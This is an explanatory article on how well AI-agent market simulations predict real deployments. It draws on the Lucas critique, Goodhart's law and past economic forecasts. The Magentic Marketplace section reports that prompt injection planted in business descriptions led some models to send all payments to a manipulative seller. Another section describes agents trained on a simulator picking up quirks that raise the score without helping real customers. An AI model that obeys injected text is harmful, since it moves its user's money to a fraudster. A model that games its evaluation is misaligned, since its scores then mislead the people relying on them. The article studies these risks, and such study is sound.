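# External validity of ecosystem simulations when agents and people adapt

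## What does a simulation of an agent ecosystem predict, and what can change after the test?

An ecosystem simulation is a simulated environment in which many AI agents, and often simulated users, interact so that developers can observe their collective behaviour before release. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, sending messages or paying. Companies have begun to connect agents to one another, so a customer's shopping agent may deal with a shop's sales agent. Testing agents one at a time misses the effects of these interactions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, and they regard simulation as the main tool for testing such systems before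 deployment.

Developers run the agents in an artificial market or office, record the outcome, and use it to predict what will happen in the real one. The prediction depends on the real system resembling the simulated one, and releasing the agents can make the two differ. Developers update their agents, customers learn which ones to trust, and competitors and fraudsters look for weaknesses to exploit. Adaptation is any change that the deployment, the rules or the test itself causes in the behaviour of agents, users or developers. Economists, financial traders and vehicle regulators faced the same problem long before language models existed.

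### The parts of a simulation: Magentic Marketplace

Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulator from Microsoft, models a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other.

In Magentic Marketplace, the environment is a central server that holds the catalogue of businesses, runs the search function, passes messages and handles payments. Each agent consists of a language model, a prompt that states its goal, and a set of tools. The tools let agents search, send text messages, send order proposals, pay, and fetch new messages. The rules allow assistants to search and pay, and service agents to answer and make proposals. The simulated users are customers, and each is only a synthetic record with a written request for one to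 three items, one or two required amenities such as live music, and a dollar value for having the request met. Many other simulations instead instruct a language model to act as a human customer, respondent or participant.

The main outcome measure is consumer welfare, the sum of every customer's utility over all completed purchases:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit equals 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose dishes cost $20 on average therefore values a correct order at $40. She gains $22 if her agent pays $18 for it, and loses $18 if the restaurant lacks the parking she asked for.

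The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran each experiment five times and changed one feature of the market at a time. When a perfect search function gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest welfare possible. Welfare was lower when the assistants had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten. Even so, the proprietary models did better than always buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of amenities.

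Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, welfare for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

Timing had the largest effect. Assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues also planted false claims in business descriptions, from invented awards to prompt injection, which is text that imitates an instruction in order to take control of the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Microsoft reports that GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business under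 prompt injection.

### External validity and two kinds of forecast

External validity here is the degree to which a simulation's results hold in the deployed system. Reid and colleagues list simplifications that lower it: short runs, few tools, tidy inputs and game-like scenarios. Adding realism helps only up to a point, because a detailed simulation may resemble a plausible market and still be hard to calibrate to the particular market where the agents will work. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that double auctions (markets in which buyers and sellers both post offers) converge less well on the competitive price when LLMs trade in them than when people do. A result from an all-agent market may therefore predict little about a market where half the traders are human.

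As a partial remedy, Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in the simulation, the developer plans for a rate of *p* × *n* in deployment, with a larger *n* where confidence in the simulation is lower. With a factor of 5, a failure in 2% of runs would mean planning for 10%. This works only for failures that occurred in the simulation, because any multiple of zero is zero, and adaptation can produce new ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation in Magentic Marketplace, but a fraudster could write a new one that it doesn't resist.

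A simulation can support two forecasts that are easy to confuse. One is about what happens if conditions stay the same, for example that fast sellers will win most of the orders when these models trade under these rules. The other is about what happens after a rule change, meaning a change in the policy, design or incentives that participants face. Suppose the platform holds back all proposals until three have arrived. The simulation can run with the new rule, and the assistants will see three offers at once. Whether the real market would behave the same way depends on what sellers do once being fast no longer wins them orders. They might cut prices, or they might put their effort into writing misleading descriptions.

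Let *Y*(*r*, *b*) be the outcome under rules *r* when participants behave according to *b*, which describes how they respond to whatever they see. The test measures *Y*(*r*₀, *b*₀). A simulation that changes only the rules to *r*₁ gives *Y*(*r*₁, *b*₀), but the real market will produce *Y*(*r*₁, *b*₁), where *b*₁ is the behaviour participants settle into under the new rules. The forecast is therefore wrong by *Y*(*r*₁, *b*₁) − *Y*(*r*₁, *b*₀). Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, the argument that relations fitted under one set of rules shift when the rules change.

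LLM agents cover some of this gap because they respond to the situation they face in each run. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more businesses when the search function returned more of them, without being reprogrammed. But the model, prompt and tools stayed the same, and no agent had to learn from earlier trades. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their markets were static, and they name repeated interaction with learning on both sides as a natural extension.

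Han, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* why economies are harder to simulate than physical systems. Unlike a planetary system, an economy has participants whose beliefs are part of its state. People and firms act on their expectations, and their actions change the prices, and sometimes the rules, from which they form their next expectations. A simulation that leaves out this updating of beliefs can still reproduce a market at one moment, but it can't show where the market will go next.

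### Four sources of change after the test

Conditions can also change when the platform doesn't change its rules. Changes after the test come from four sources, and some are much easier to foresee than others.

The most predictable change is that developers alter the agents, for example by replacing the model inside a shopping assistant. Reid and colleagues point out that even a new tool or a reworded prompt in effect makes it a different agent. Magentic Marketplace gives a small example with two models from one family. Qwen3-14b often failed to complete a payment, whereas the smaller but newer Qwen3-4b-2507 did pay but was easy to manipulate. A developer who switched from the first to the second would have replaced one failure with another. The effect of an update is hard to guess beforehand. Developers know when their own updates are coming and can rerun the simulation, but they get no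 notice of other companies' updates.

Users also adapt, by trying another assistant when they receive a wrong answer. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, built this reaction into a test of seven language models on 500 factual questions. Ten simulated users chose a model for each question and used a simple rule to update their preferences according to whether the answer was correct. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same score on the ordinary benchmark (27.7 and 27.6), yet in one market DeepSeek received 21.0% of the questions and Llama 14.4%. Entry time also affected market share. Qwen3, the best model on the benchmark, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the run when it had been present from the start, and 36.0% when it entered halfway. Its share would have been 28.9% if the questions had been divided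 in proportion to benchmark scores.

The experiment had ten users, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and the providers never changed their products in response. It is better evidence that user switching can separate market success from test scores than of how large the gap would be. Dissatisfied users will predictably leave, but which product they settle on depends on chance events early on. How closely simulated users' reactions match those of real people is a separate problem.

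Other firms and attackers respond to what they can gain. A restaurant that learns of the first-proposal bias would gain more from buying a faster reply system than from improving its food, and Bansal and colleagues expect sellers to compete on speed in this way. Sellers in their simulation had this incentive but could not invest in speed. Makers of shopping agents could also remove the bias by having the agent wait for several offers, and sellers who had paid for speed would have wasted their money. We can therefore use the incentive to predict what competitors will try to do, but not who will act first. Attackers are even harder to predict. The researchers wrote the manipulation experiment's five tactics in advance, whereas a real attacker can drop tactics that fail and try others.

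The last source of change is the developers' own use of the simulator. A company might train its shopping agent on Magentic Marketplace until the welfare score stops rising. Microsoft has published the code and data, so any company could do this, and Han and colleagues recommend training agents inside simulated economies to improve both the agents and the economies. But the agent risks learning features peculiar to the simulator. For instance, Magentic Marketplace generates a set of candidate businesses around each customer's order, which doesn't happen in any real city. An agent that relied on this would score better in the test without serving real customers better.

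Goodhart's law is the usual name for this last problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart suggested that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His subject, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, was monetary targeting, then a new practice of steering an economy by setting goals for money supply growth. An explainer from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Rings, marriages and births may be correlated, but couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

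Later writers extended the idea from economic policy to any metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to cases where people optimise a useful metric so hard that further gains are worthless or harmful. The same pressure can be expected on an ecosystem simulation's score whenever it decides a release or a sale. The simulation cannot be used to measure how much of a gain is spurious, because the only score it produces is the one being optimised.

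### What simulation studies hold constant

Many published simulations exclude most of these changes by assumption. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is unusually explicit about this. It proposes an auction platform on which teams of AI agents bid for tasks, and tests the idea in a simulation with ten agent profiles drawn from a public registry of software tools. Its stated assumptions include fixed capabilities, complete information about tasks and other agents, honest reporting by every agent, stable competitive conditions, and simplified tasks. Assuming fixed capabilities rules out updates to the agents, and assuming stable conditions rules out shocks and unpredictable behaviour, including much of what users, rivals and attackers might do.

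Honest reporting is the riskiest assumption, because an auction rewards bidders for looking capable. The simulation infers each agent's abilities by matching keywords against the descriptions of its tools. It uses seven keywords for file operations, including "file", "read" and "copy". An agent with one tool whose description contains two of them scores 2/7, or about 0.29. If its owner added the other five words, the score would rise to 1, though the tool could do nothing new. Magentic Marketplace, where false descriptions won orders from several models, suggests that some sellers would try this.

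Across 1,350 trials, the auction reached an average quality of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for random assignment and 0.939 for a rule that minimised cost, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07. Modest exaggeration by bidders could plausibly erase the auction's small lead over random assignment. Yang and colleagues claim only that the design is theoretically viable and say that it is not ready for production.

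Holding agents constant shows what caused a result. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), every trader runs on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, with the same selfish instructions, so any difference between runs comes from the market rules under study. But this also limits the finding to populations of identical agents. *Market-Bench* (2026) has 20 agents trading over six time steps. Its buyers have no memory of earlier dealings, so they cannot stop going to a seller who treated them badly, which is one of the first things a real customer would do.

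*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) introduces Bazaar, a repeated auction in which customers' tastes shift partway through, to test whether LLM merchants revise what they had learned. The merchants must adapt to these shifts, which represent outside events such as trends and seasons rather than customers' reactions to the merchants. In an August 2026 survey of the field, Han and colleagues found that most work still uses the simpler kinds of agent and environment, and that simulations with self-evolving agents or a lasting connection to real data remain rare.

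## What is the Lucas critique, and how much does it matter in practice?

The Lucas critique comes from a 1976 paper by the American economist Robert Lucas, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Governments at the time used large statistical models of the economy to guide policy. Economists fitted these models to past data, ran them under alternative policies and compared the results. Most of the major models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued that such simulations could not, even in principle, give useful information about what a new policy would do. Even a model that described the economy perfectly until the policy changed could be wrong afterwards.

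### The argument

The models had the general form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here *y* is the state of the economy (output, prices and so on), *x* contains the variables set outside the model, including policy variables such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. The parameters θ, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend, are estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists fed a new series of *x* into the model and left θ unchanged.

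But θ is a summary of people's decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A household that receives a tax rebate will spend more of it if it expects another one next year. Holding θ fixed while policy changes therefore amounts to assuming that people's expectations about policy stay the same when the policy doesn't. Lucas proposed writing down the rule that generates *x*, with its own parameters λ and random deviations η, and letting θ depend on it:

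x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A change in λ affects the economy by changing *x* directly and by changing θ as people revise their decisions. The usual simulations included only the change in *x*.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A company uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent approves a share *a* of claims, and people submit 40*a* false claims a day, since cheating is more attractive when it is more likely to work. Here *a* corresponds to λ, and the number of false claims corresponds to θ. At *a* = 0.5, the company's data show 20 false claims a day, of which the agent pays 10. The company considers raising the approval rate to 0.9 to please honest customers. A simulation that holds false claims at 20 predicts that the agent will pay 18 of them a day. In fact, people submit 36 and the agent pays 32.4. The simulation predicts an increase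 of 8 false claims paid per day, but the actual increase is 22.4.

More data collected under the old rule would not have helped. Twenty false claims at *a* = 0.5 fit 40*a*, a constant 20, and 80*a*² equally well, and the last of these would mean 64.8 false claims at *a* = 0.9. To choose between these formulas, the company needs data from other approval rates or a theory of why people cheat.

Lucas found errors of a similar size in the best existing estimates of a real policy's effect, that of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. These estimates, by the economists Hall and Jorgenson, treated every change in the credit as permanent. Governments often want the credit to be temporary so that firms buy equipment sooner, before it ends. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit had about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that lasts a year and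 returns after five years on average, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic lag to reduce the ratio somewhat.

### Why a good forecast is no evidence about a new policy

Lucas thought the statistical models of the 1970s predicted the next few quarters well because forecasters kept adjusting them. Forecasters re-estimated their equations, gave little weight to old data, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all went in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts over time, because they let a forecaster follow the drift without knowing its cause. Next quarter's forecast will be good because θ can't move far in three months. Over many years the drift has no limit, so accuracy over a quarter is not evidence of accuracy in the long run and is not a reason to trust the models' policy simulations. In the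 refund example, a forecast of 10 false payments a day is right until the company changes the approval rate.

His main case was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Lucas built a small model in which this pattern appears in the data but is useless as a guide to policy. Each seller sees the price of his own product but not the general price level. When his price rises, he can't tell whether customers want more of his product or whether all prices are rising. He guesses that it is partly both, and produces somewhat more. Added up over all sellers, this gives

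output − normal output = *s* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who fits a line to these data will find a stable relation and may advise the government to aim for 4% permanently. But once sellers expect 4%, output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

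The slope *s* also depends on policy. In the model it equals *b* × τ² / (τ² + σ²), where *b* measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If τ² and σ² are equal, *s* is half of *b*. If erratic policy then triples σ², *s* falls to a quarter of *b*, because sellers learn that a higher price usually means inflation and respond to it less. A government that tried to exploit the relation by repeatedly surprising people would weaken it.

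### Invariant parameters, and what they could be in an AI agent

Economists responded to the critique by modeling quantities that stay the same when the rules change, called invariant parameters. The usual candidates are preferences and technology. In the Phillips curve model, *b* is an invariant parameter because it reflects how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas expected *b* to be reasonably stable over time, whereas expected inflation and σ² would change with policy.

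The same can be done for refunds. Suppose that 40 people a day would consider a false claim for $50, and that each has a personal cost of cheating, made up of effort, risk and conscience. If these costs are spread evenly between $0 and $50, and people cheat when the expected payment exceeds their cost, then half of them cheat at *a* = 0.5 and 90% at *a* = 0.9, which matches the formula 40*a*. This model can also predict the effect of a rule that the company has never tried, such as making claimants first pay $10 in postage, which the formula doesn't account for. At *a* = 0.9, the expected gain would fall from $45 to $35, so 28 people would cheat and the agent would pay 25.2 false claims. The prediction still assumes that personal costs don't change, and they would fall if someone published a template for convincing false claims.

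People's responses to a new rule are also predictable only if they understand it. Lucas held that responses are predictable when a government announces a clear rule and keeps to it. If policy changes through unexplained decisions, people discover the new pattern slowly, and nobody can predict what they will believe in the meantime. A platform that changes its ranking or approval rules in secret creates the same difficulty for its own forecasters.

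Human preferences change slowly. A language-model agent has no obvious equivalent to these slow-changing preferences, because its developer can replace its weights (the numbers that training produces), prompt and tools overnight. An operator can tell a shopping agent to find the lowest price today and the fastest delivery tomorrow. Even if the weights, prompt and tools stay the same, a memory of earlier dealings can change what the agent does.

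A developer can run one exact version of an agent under ten different rules and record how its behaviour changes, which traces out θ(λ) directly. Economists can't do this with a population. If customers sent their own agents to claim refunds, for example, the company could test a known agent at every approval rate from 0 to 1. The results would hold until someone changed the agent. Whether someone does depends on the people behind it, and invariant parameters are more likely to be found in those people's goals and constraints. A firm that sells through an agent will probably still want profit after a rule change, and it will still face computing costs and legal limits. A forecast built on these would treat the agent's prompt and model as choices that its operator makes in response to the rules, much as Lucas treated a firm's investment. It would be less exact than a test of a fixed agent,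 but more likely to hold after the next update.

### Tests of the critique on economic data

It is hard to dispute that θ can depend on λ, but the argument alone doesn't show that the dependence is large. In *Rational Expectations Forecasts From Nonrational Models*, Anderson (1978) took two existing models of the US economy and simulated different rates of money growth, assuming that people form their expectations rationally. His results indicated that the problem could matter a great deal quantitatively. The calculation measures the error if people do forecast rationally, but it doesn't test whether they do.

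In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper, and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Several studies had found evidence against it using a test of "super exogeneity". For this test, researchers find a period in which the policy rule shifted and check whether the equation for people's behaviour shifted as well. If only the rule shifted, the critique does not apply to that equation. Ericsson and Irons illustrated the test with the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

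A test that finds no evidence of the Lucas critique is informative only if it would have detected the critique had it applied. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used an artificial economy in which the critique was true and quantitatively important, and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Macroeconomic samples are nearly always small, since forty years of quarterly data provide only 160 observations.

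Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a further weakness in standard tests, which assume that the random part of each equation is equally variable before and after the policy change. A change of policy can alter this variability too, and a noisy early period can then hide a shift in the parameters. They ran 20,000 simulations of an economy in which the central bank at first raised interest rates by 0.4 points for each point of inflation and later by 1.5 points, roughly as the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. They then counted how often each test detected that people's behaviour had changed.

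| Simulated change in policy | Equation | Standard test | Test allowing for changed variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5, with 82 quarters before and 61 after | Output | 3% | 17% |
| | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4 to 1.5, with 150 quarters before and after | Output | 3% | 12% |
| | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| 1.5 to 2.5, with 82 quarters before and 61 after | Output | 6% | 16% |
| | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

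Lubik and Surico set the tests to give a false alarm 5% of the time, so the standard test on output did no better than chance. The corrected test is much better at detecting shifts in inflation after a large policy change, but it still misses most shifts in output.

They then applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in output or inflation. The corrected test found breaks in both and in the interest-rate rule, with estimated dates of 1980 for the rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. The critique would predict this order, with people responding after the central bank changed course. But there were other upheavals in the early 1980s, and break dates can't show which change caused the breaks.

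An opposing explanation is that the effect is real but small. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also simulated an economy of forward-looking people and imposed policy shifts as large as the historical ones. The fitted relations barely changed. He suggests that a relation may look stable because the policy changes were too small or because behaviour depends only weakly on the policy rule. He also objected that Lindé's artificial economy was of a type that reproduces real data poorly. Lubik and Surico found larger effects, partly because policy before 1980 was too weak in their model to anchor inflation, and the later change removed this instability. When they simulated a milder change, from 1.5 to 2.5, the effects shrank. The importance of the critique thus depends heavily on the kind of policy change.

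The proposed cure has also had mixed results. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compared two models built on forward-looking decisions with a "backward-looking" one, which relates today's inflation and output to their past values. If the cure works, the forward-looking models should hold up better when policy changes. But on US data from 1966 to 1997, with breaks at the known dates of Federal Reserve changes, the tests rejected stability for both forward-looking models but not for the backward-looking one.

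The result is weaker evidence for backward-looking models than it seems. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the tests also rejected the stability of the backward-looking model, though less strongly. The worst forward-looking model already fitted the data very poorly, and its failure on the stability test came entirely from a shift in average levels. The comparison does show that a model can describe rational people with stable preferences and still be wrong about their preferences, their constraints or how they form expectations. A simulation therefore deserves no extra trust just because its LLM agents reason about their goals, until someone has checked its predictions across an actual rule change.

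### Changes too small to matter

Christopher Sims accepted the logic of the critique but thought economists had drawn far too much from it. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) called it a "cautionary footnote" to the usual methods. In his view, a permanent change of rule is rare almost by definition. Most policy swings back and forth as political fortunes change, and the public knows this. Past data therefore contain people's responses to a range of policies, including the effect on their expectations.

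Sims illustrated this with a tax on peanuts. The tax's effect depends on both supply and demand, but if the government has varied the tax often enough, an economist can estimate its effect on prices without studying either. Similarly, a refund company that had tried approval rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for long enough would have seen 10, 19.6 and 32.4 false payments a day. It could then predict the result of 0.8 quite well without a theory of cheating. The danger, as with every statistical model, is in going beyond past experience. Sims added that a policy can do this through its timing alone. If a policy variable normally moves randomly up or down by about 3% a quarter, twelve 3% increases in a row are unprecedented, even though each increase is ordinary.

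*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offers a way to measure whether a policy action is likely to change people's beliefs about policy. In its model, monetary policy switches at random between a regime of low money growth, which lasts 30 years on average, and one of high growth, which lasts 10. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and updates its beliefs with each new figure. A policy action has a direct effect, which occurs even if beliefs stay the same, and a further effect if people come to think that the regime has changed. An ordinary linear model captures only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by its normal standard deviation over the same period. They call an action modest if the result is well below 2, because the action then looks like ordinary policy and gives people no reason to change their beliefs.

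Suppose the refund agent's daily approval rate varies independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single day at 58% is 1.6 standard deviations above normal for a day, but it raises a twenty-day total by less than 0.4 standard deviations. Twenty days at 53% each look harmless alone, but their total is 2.7 standard deviations above normal, and regular claimants may well notice. Leeper and Zha found the same pattern in their model, where a small but persistent change was more likely to upset the forecast than a large brief one.

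Many of the actions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this measure, including some large enough to matter for the economy. Harrison (2014) recommends the same check for simulations in which a central bank announces its future interest rates. A high value is a warning, not proof of an error, because the new regime people come to believe in may hardly differ from the old one.

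Both Sims's defence and the modesty measure rely on a record of how policy varied in the past and how people responded. The Federal Reserve has decades of such data. A developer about to release a new population of agents has none from the real system, and the variation inside the simulation is whatever the developer put there. A platform that is already running can build up a record by changing its rules in small steps and observing the response to each, but a first release is entirely outside past experience. The agents may also notice a policy change sooner than the public in these models does, since software can compare every transaction with the last thousand and detect a shift of 3 points long before a human customer would.

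## Which forecasts of how people would adapt have come true?

Economists have occasionally forecast how people would behave under a rule that was not yet in force, then checked their forecasts. The best-known cases concern a railway, a school subsidy, a sales force's pay and a school admissions system. In each, the researchers estimated people's preferences from choices under the old rules, then predicted what people with the same preferences would do under the new ones. This approach follows from Lucas's argument for invariant parameters. Much of what they forecast came true, and some of the largest errors were unrelated to how people choose.

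### Incentives with a price attached

PROGRESA was a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing families who received the subsidy with families who did not. Todd and Wolpin (2002, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*) tried to predict that effect with a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They fitted the model only to families without the subsidy, using the control group and the treatment group before payments began.

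Researchers can use such data to estimate the effect of a subsidy because children's wages differ between communities. Suppose a family has income *y*, its child could earn *w* by working, and the subsidy for attending school is *t*. The family ends up with *y* + *t* if the child attends and *y* + *w* if the child works. An unsubsidised family with income *y* + *t*, whose child could earn *w* − *t*, faces the same two amounts. For example, a family with an income of 100, a child's wage of 30 and a subsidy of 10 should decide like an unsubsidised family with an income of 110 and a child's wage of 20. Such unsubsidised families already exist, so researchers can observe their choices. This assumes that parents don't care where the money comes from, and that places with low wages for children don't also differ in how much parents value school.

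The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), reports that the predicted effects "track the experimental results". This is a demanding comparison because the randomised experiment separates the subsidy's effect from everything else that changed in those years.

Misra and Nair (2010), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, correctly predicted how salespeople would respond to a new pay scheme. They studied a large American maker of contact lenses, using three years of data on 87 salespeople. The pay schemes in their model can include commissions, quotas, bonuses and "ratcheting", which means that a good result this year raises next year's target. Salespeople in the model look ahead, so one just short of a quota has a reason to work harder, and one who has passed it may hold back to keep the next target low. Misra and Nair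 used the model to find a better scheme, and the company adopted their recommendations. The salespeople's behaviour and output then changed as predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. The predicted change in behaviour is better evidence for the model than the rise in revenue, which could have had other causes.

New pay terms can also change who wants the job. A later study, *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management*, therefore models hiring, dismissal, training and resignations as well as effort. It too compares its predictions with results in the field.

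### A railway nobody had ridden

The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was under construction in San Francisco when the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use it. His model, the multinomial logit, gives the probability that a person chooses option *i* as

P(*i*) = exp(V*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(V*ⱼ*)

V is a score that adds up an option's cost, travel time, walking time and so on, each multiplied by a weight estimated from past choices. BART would have a fare and a travel time, as a bus does, so McFadden's team could score it before it opened.

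McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2% (McFadden, 2002, *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*). The official forecast was about 15%. BART's planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual number was 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

The detailed results are less favorable to the model. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, describes a version fitted to 771 workers before BART opened and compares its predictions with the choices of a second sample taken afterwards. The right-hand columns below show the same comparison after Train removed the option of walking to a BART station and the four people who chose it.

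| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |

McFadden's published figures match the right-hand columns in every row. The famous 6.3% therefore appears to leave out the model's worst error, which Train could identify only after BART had opened. The full model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of work trips, which is closer to the official forecast than to the 6.8% observed in the sample. The sample was also small. Four people made up 0.63% of it, which implies about 635 workers and 43 BART riders, so chance alone could shift the observed share by about two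 percentage points either way. McFadden wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

Train considered three possible causes of the error. The first was the logit formula, which makes a new option draw customers from all existing options in proportion to their shares, whereas a new rail line might draw more heavily on bus passengers. But two models without this property still overpredicted public transport use, by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the original. A second explanation fitted better. Data from after BART opened showed that walking to it had some drawback that the model did not measure and that taking the bus did not share, so no survey of bus passengers could have revealed it.

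The third cause was an error in the 1975 walking times, which the team had taken from a simulation of the transport network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet but left the walking times unchanged. The average walk to a bus in the pre-BART data was 1.78 times as long as in the later data, although bus services had hardly changed. Train regarded these conclusions as tentative until the team had recalculated the times by hand.

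### A sound model of choice and a wrong guess about who would choose

Boston assigns children to public schools using ranked lists their families submit. Until 2013 the city had three zones, and families chose mainly among the 25 to 30 elementary schools in their own zone. In 2014 it replaced the zones with a menu of schools based on each family's address. A typical applicant to K1, the first of two kindergarten years, lost sixteen options, gained three and kept nine.

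Pathak and Shi (2014), in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, published their forecasts before they had any data on the new choices. For each of 14 neighbourhoods, they forecast the chance of a place at a top-tier school, the average distance to the assigned school and the number of children left without a place. They used a logit model like McFadden's, fitted to earlier rankings, whose inputs included school test scores, walking distance and siblings. For comparison, they made the same forecasts with a rule of thumb that needed no fitting. Under this rule, families prefer a school where the child or a sibling is already enrolled, then a school in a better performance tier, then a nearer one.

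The follow-up, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (Pathak and Shi, 2018), found that the logit model did better than the rule of thumb for K1. For K2, when schooling becomes compulsory, the rule did about as well overall and slightly better on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi then repeated the forecasts using the children who had actually applied, and the logit model did better in both grades. Refitting the model to the 2014 rankings barely improved it, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same.

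Most of the error came from the forecast of who would apply, which Pathak and Shi had based on the previous four years. More children than expected moved up from K1 to K2, probably because they had misunderstood how the school system handled these children. Fewer new families applied, although the numbers had been rising. A separate office had also changed the test that determines which children can enter programmes for English learners, and the enrolment staff did not foresee this change. The rule of thumb did well in K2 only because its errors about applicants offset its errors about choices.

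Pathak and Shi concluded that a better forecast might have led Boston to choose a different admissions plan. They compared eight possible plans. Nobody could observe the plans that the city rejected, so they used the logit model refitted to the 2014 data as their reference. With the old preferences and the actual applicants, 5% of the comparisons between plans were reversed relative to the reference. The share was 16% with the forecast applicants and nearly a third with the rule of thumb.

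An ecosystem simulation makes the same kind of assumption when it fixes the number and mix of participants, as Magentic Marketplace did. Pathak and Shi recommend repeating a forecast with a range of such inputs and reporting whether the conclusion holds for all of them. For an agent market, that would mean varying the share of customers who use an agent, the number of sellers and the number of fraudsters. Repeating the forecast this way takes little extra work, and in Boston it would have been more useful than a more complex model of choice, which performed almost identically to the simple one.

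### What the accurate forecasts had in common

In all four cases the researchers could write down what people stood to gain or lose, such as a fare, a subsidy or a commission. Forecasting was also easier in Boston because the assignment algorithm gave families no reason to misstate their preferences, either before or after the reform. If the old system had rewarded tactical rankings, the researchers would have had to work out families' true preferences from their tactics and then predict new tactics.

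The new choices were also close to ones that people had already made. In Boston, about 10% of the schools that K1 applicants ranked in their top five had not been open to them before. Driving to a BART station resembled driving to a bus stop, and the full model forecast a 3.9% share for it, against an actual 5.2%. But walking to BART turned out to differ from anything in the data, and the model's forecast for it was twelve times too high.

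Preferences are more likely to stay stable over a short period. Pathak and Shi tested their forecasts in the first year of the new system. A school's test scores and racial make-up had had little time to change, because they still depended mainly on older pupils admitted under the old rules. Over ten years, families might move house to get a better menu of schools, and schools might gain or lose their reputations, but the test doesn't cover these slower changes. Also, no one in Boston or on BART profited from making the forecast wrong, as an attacker on a trading platform would.

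### Forecasts recorded in advance

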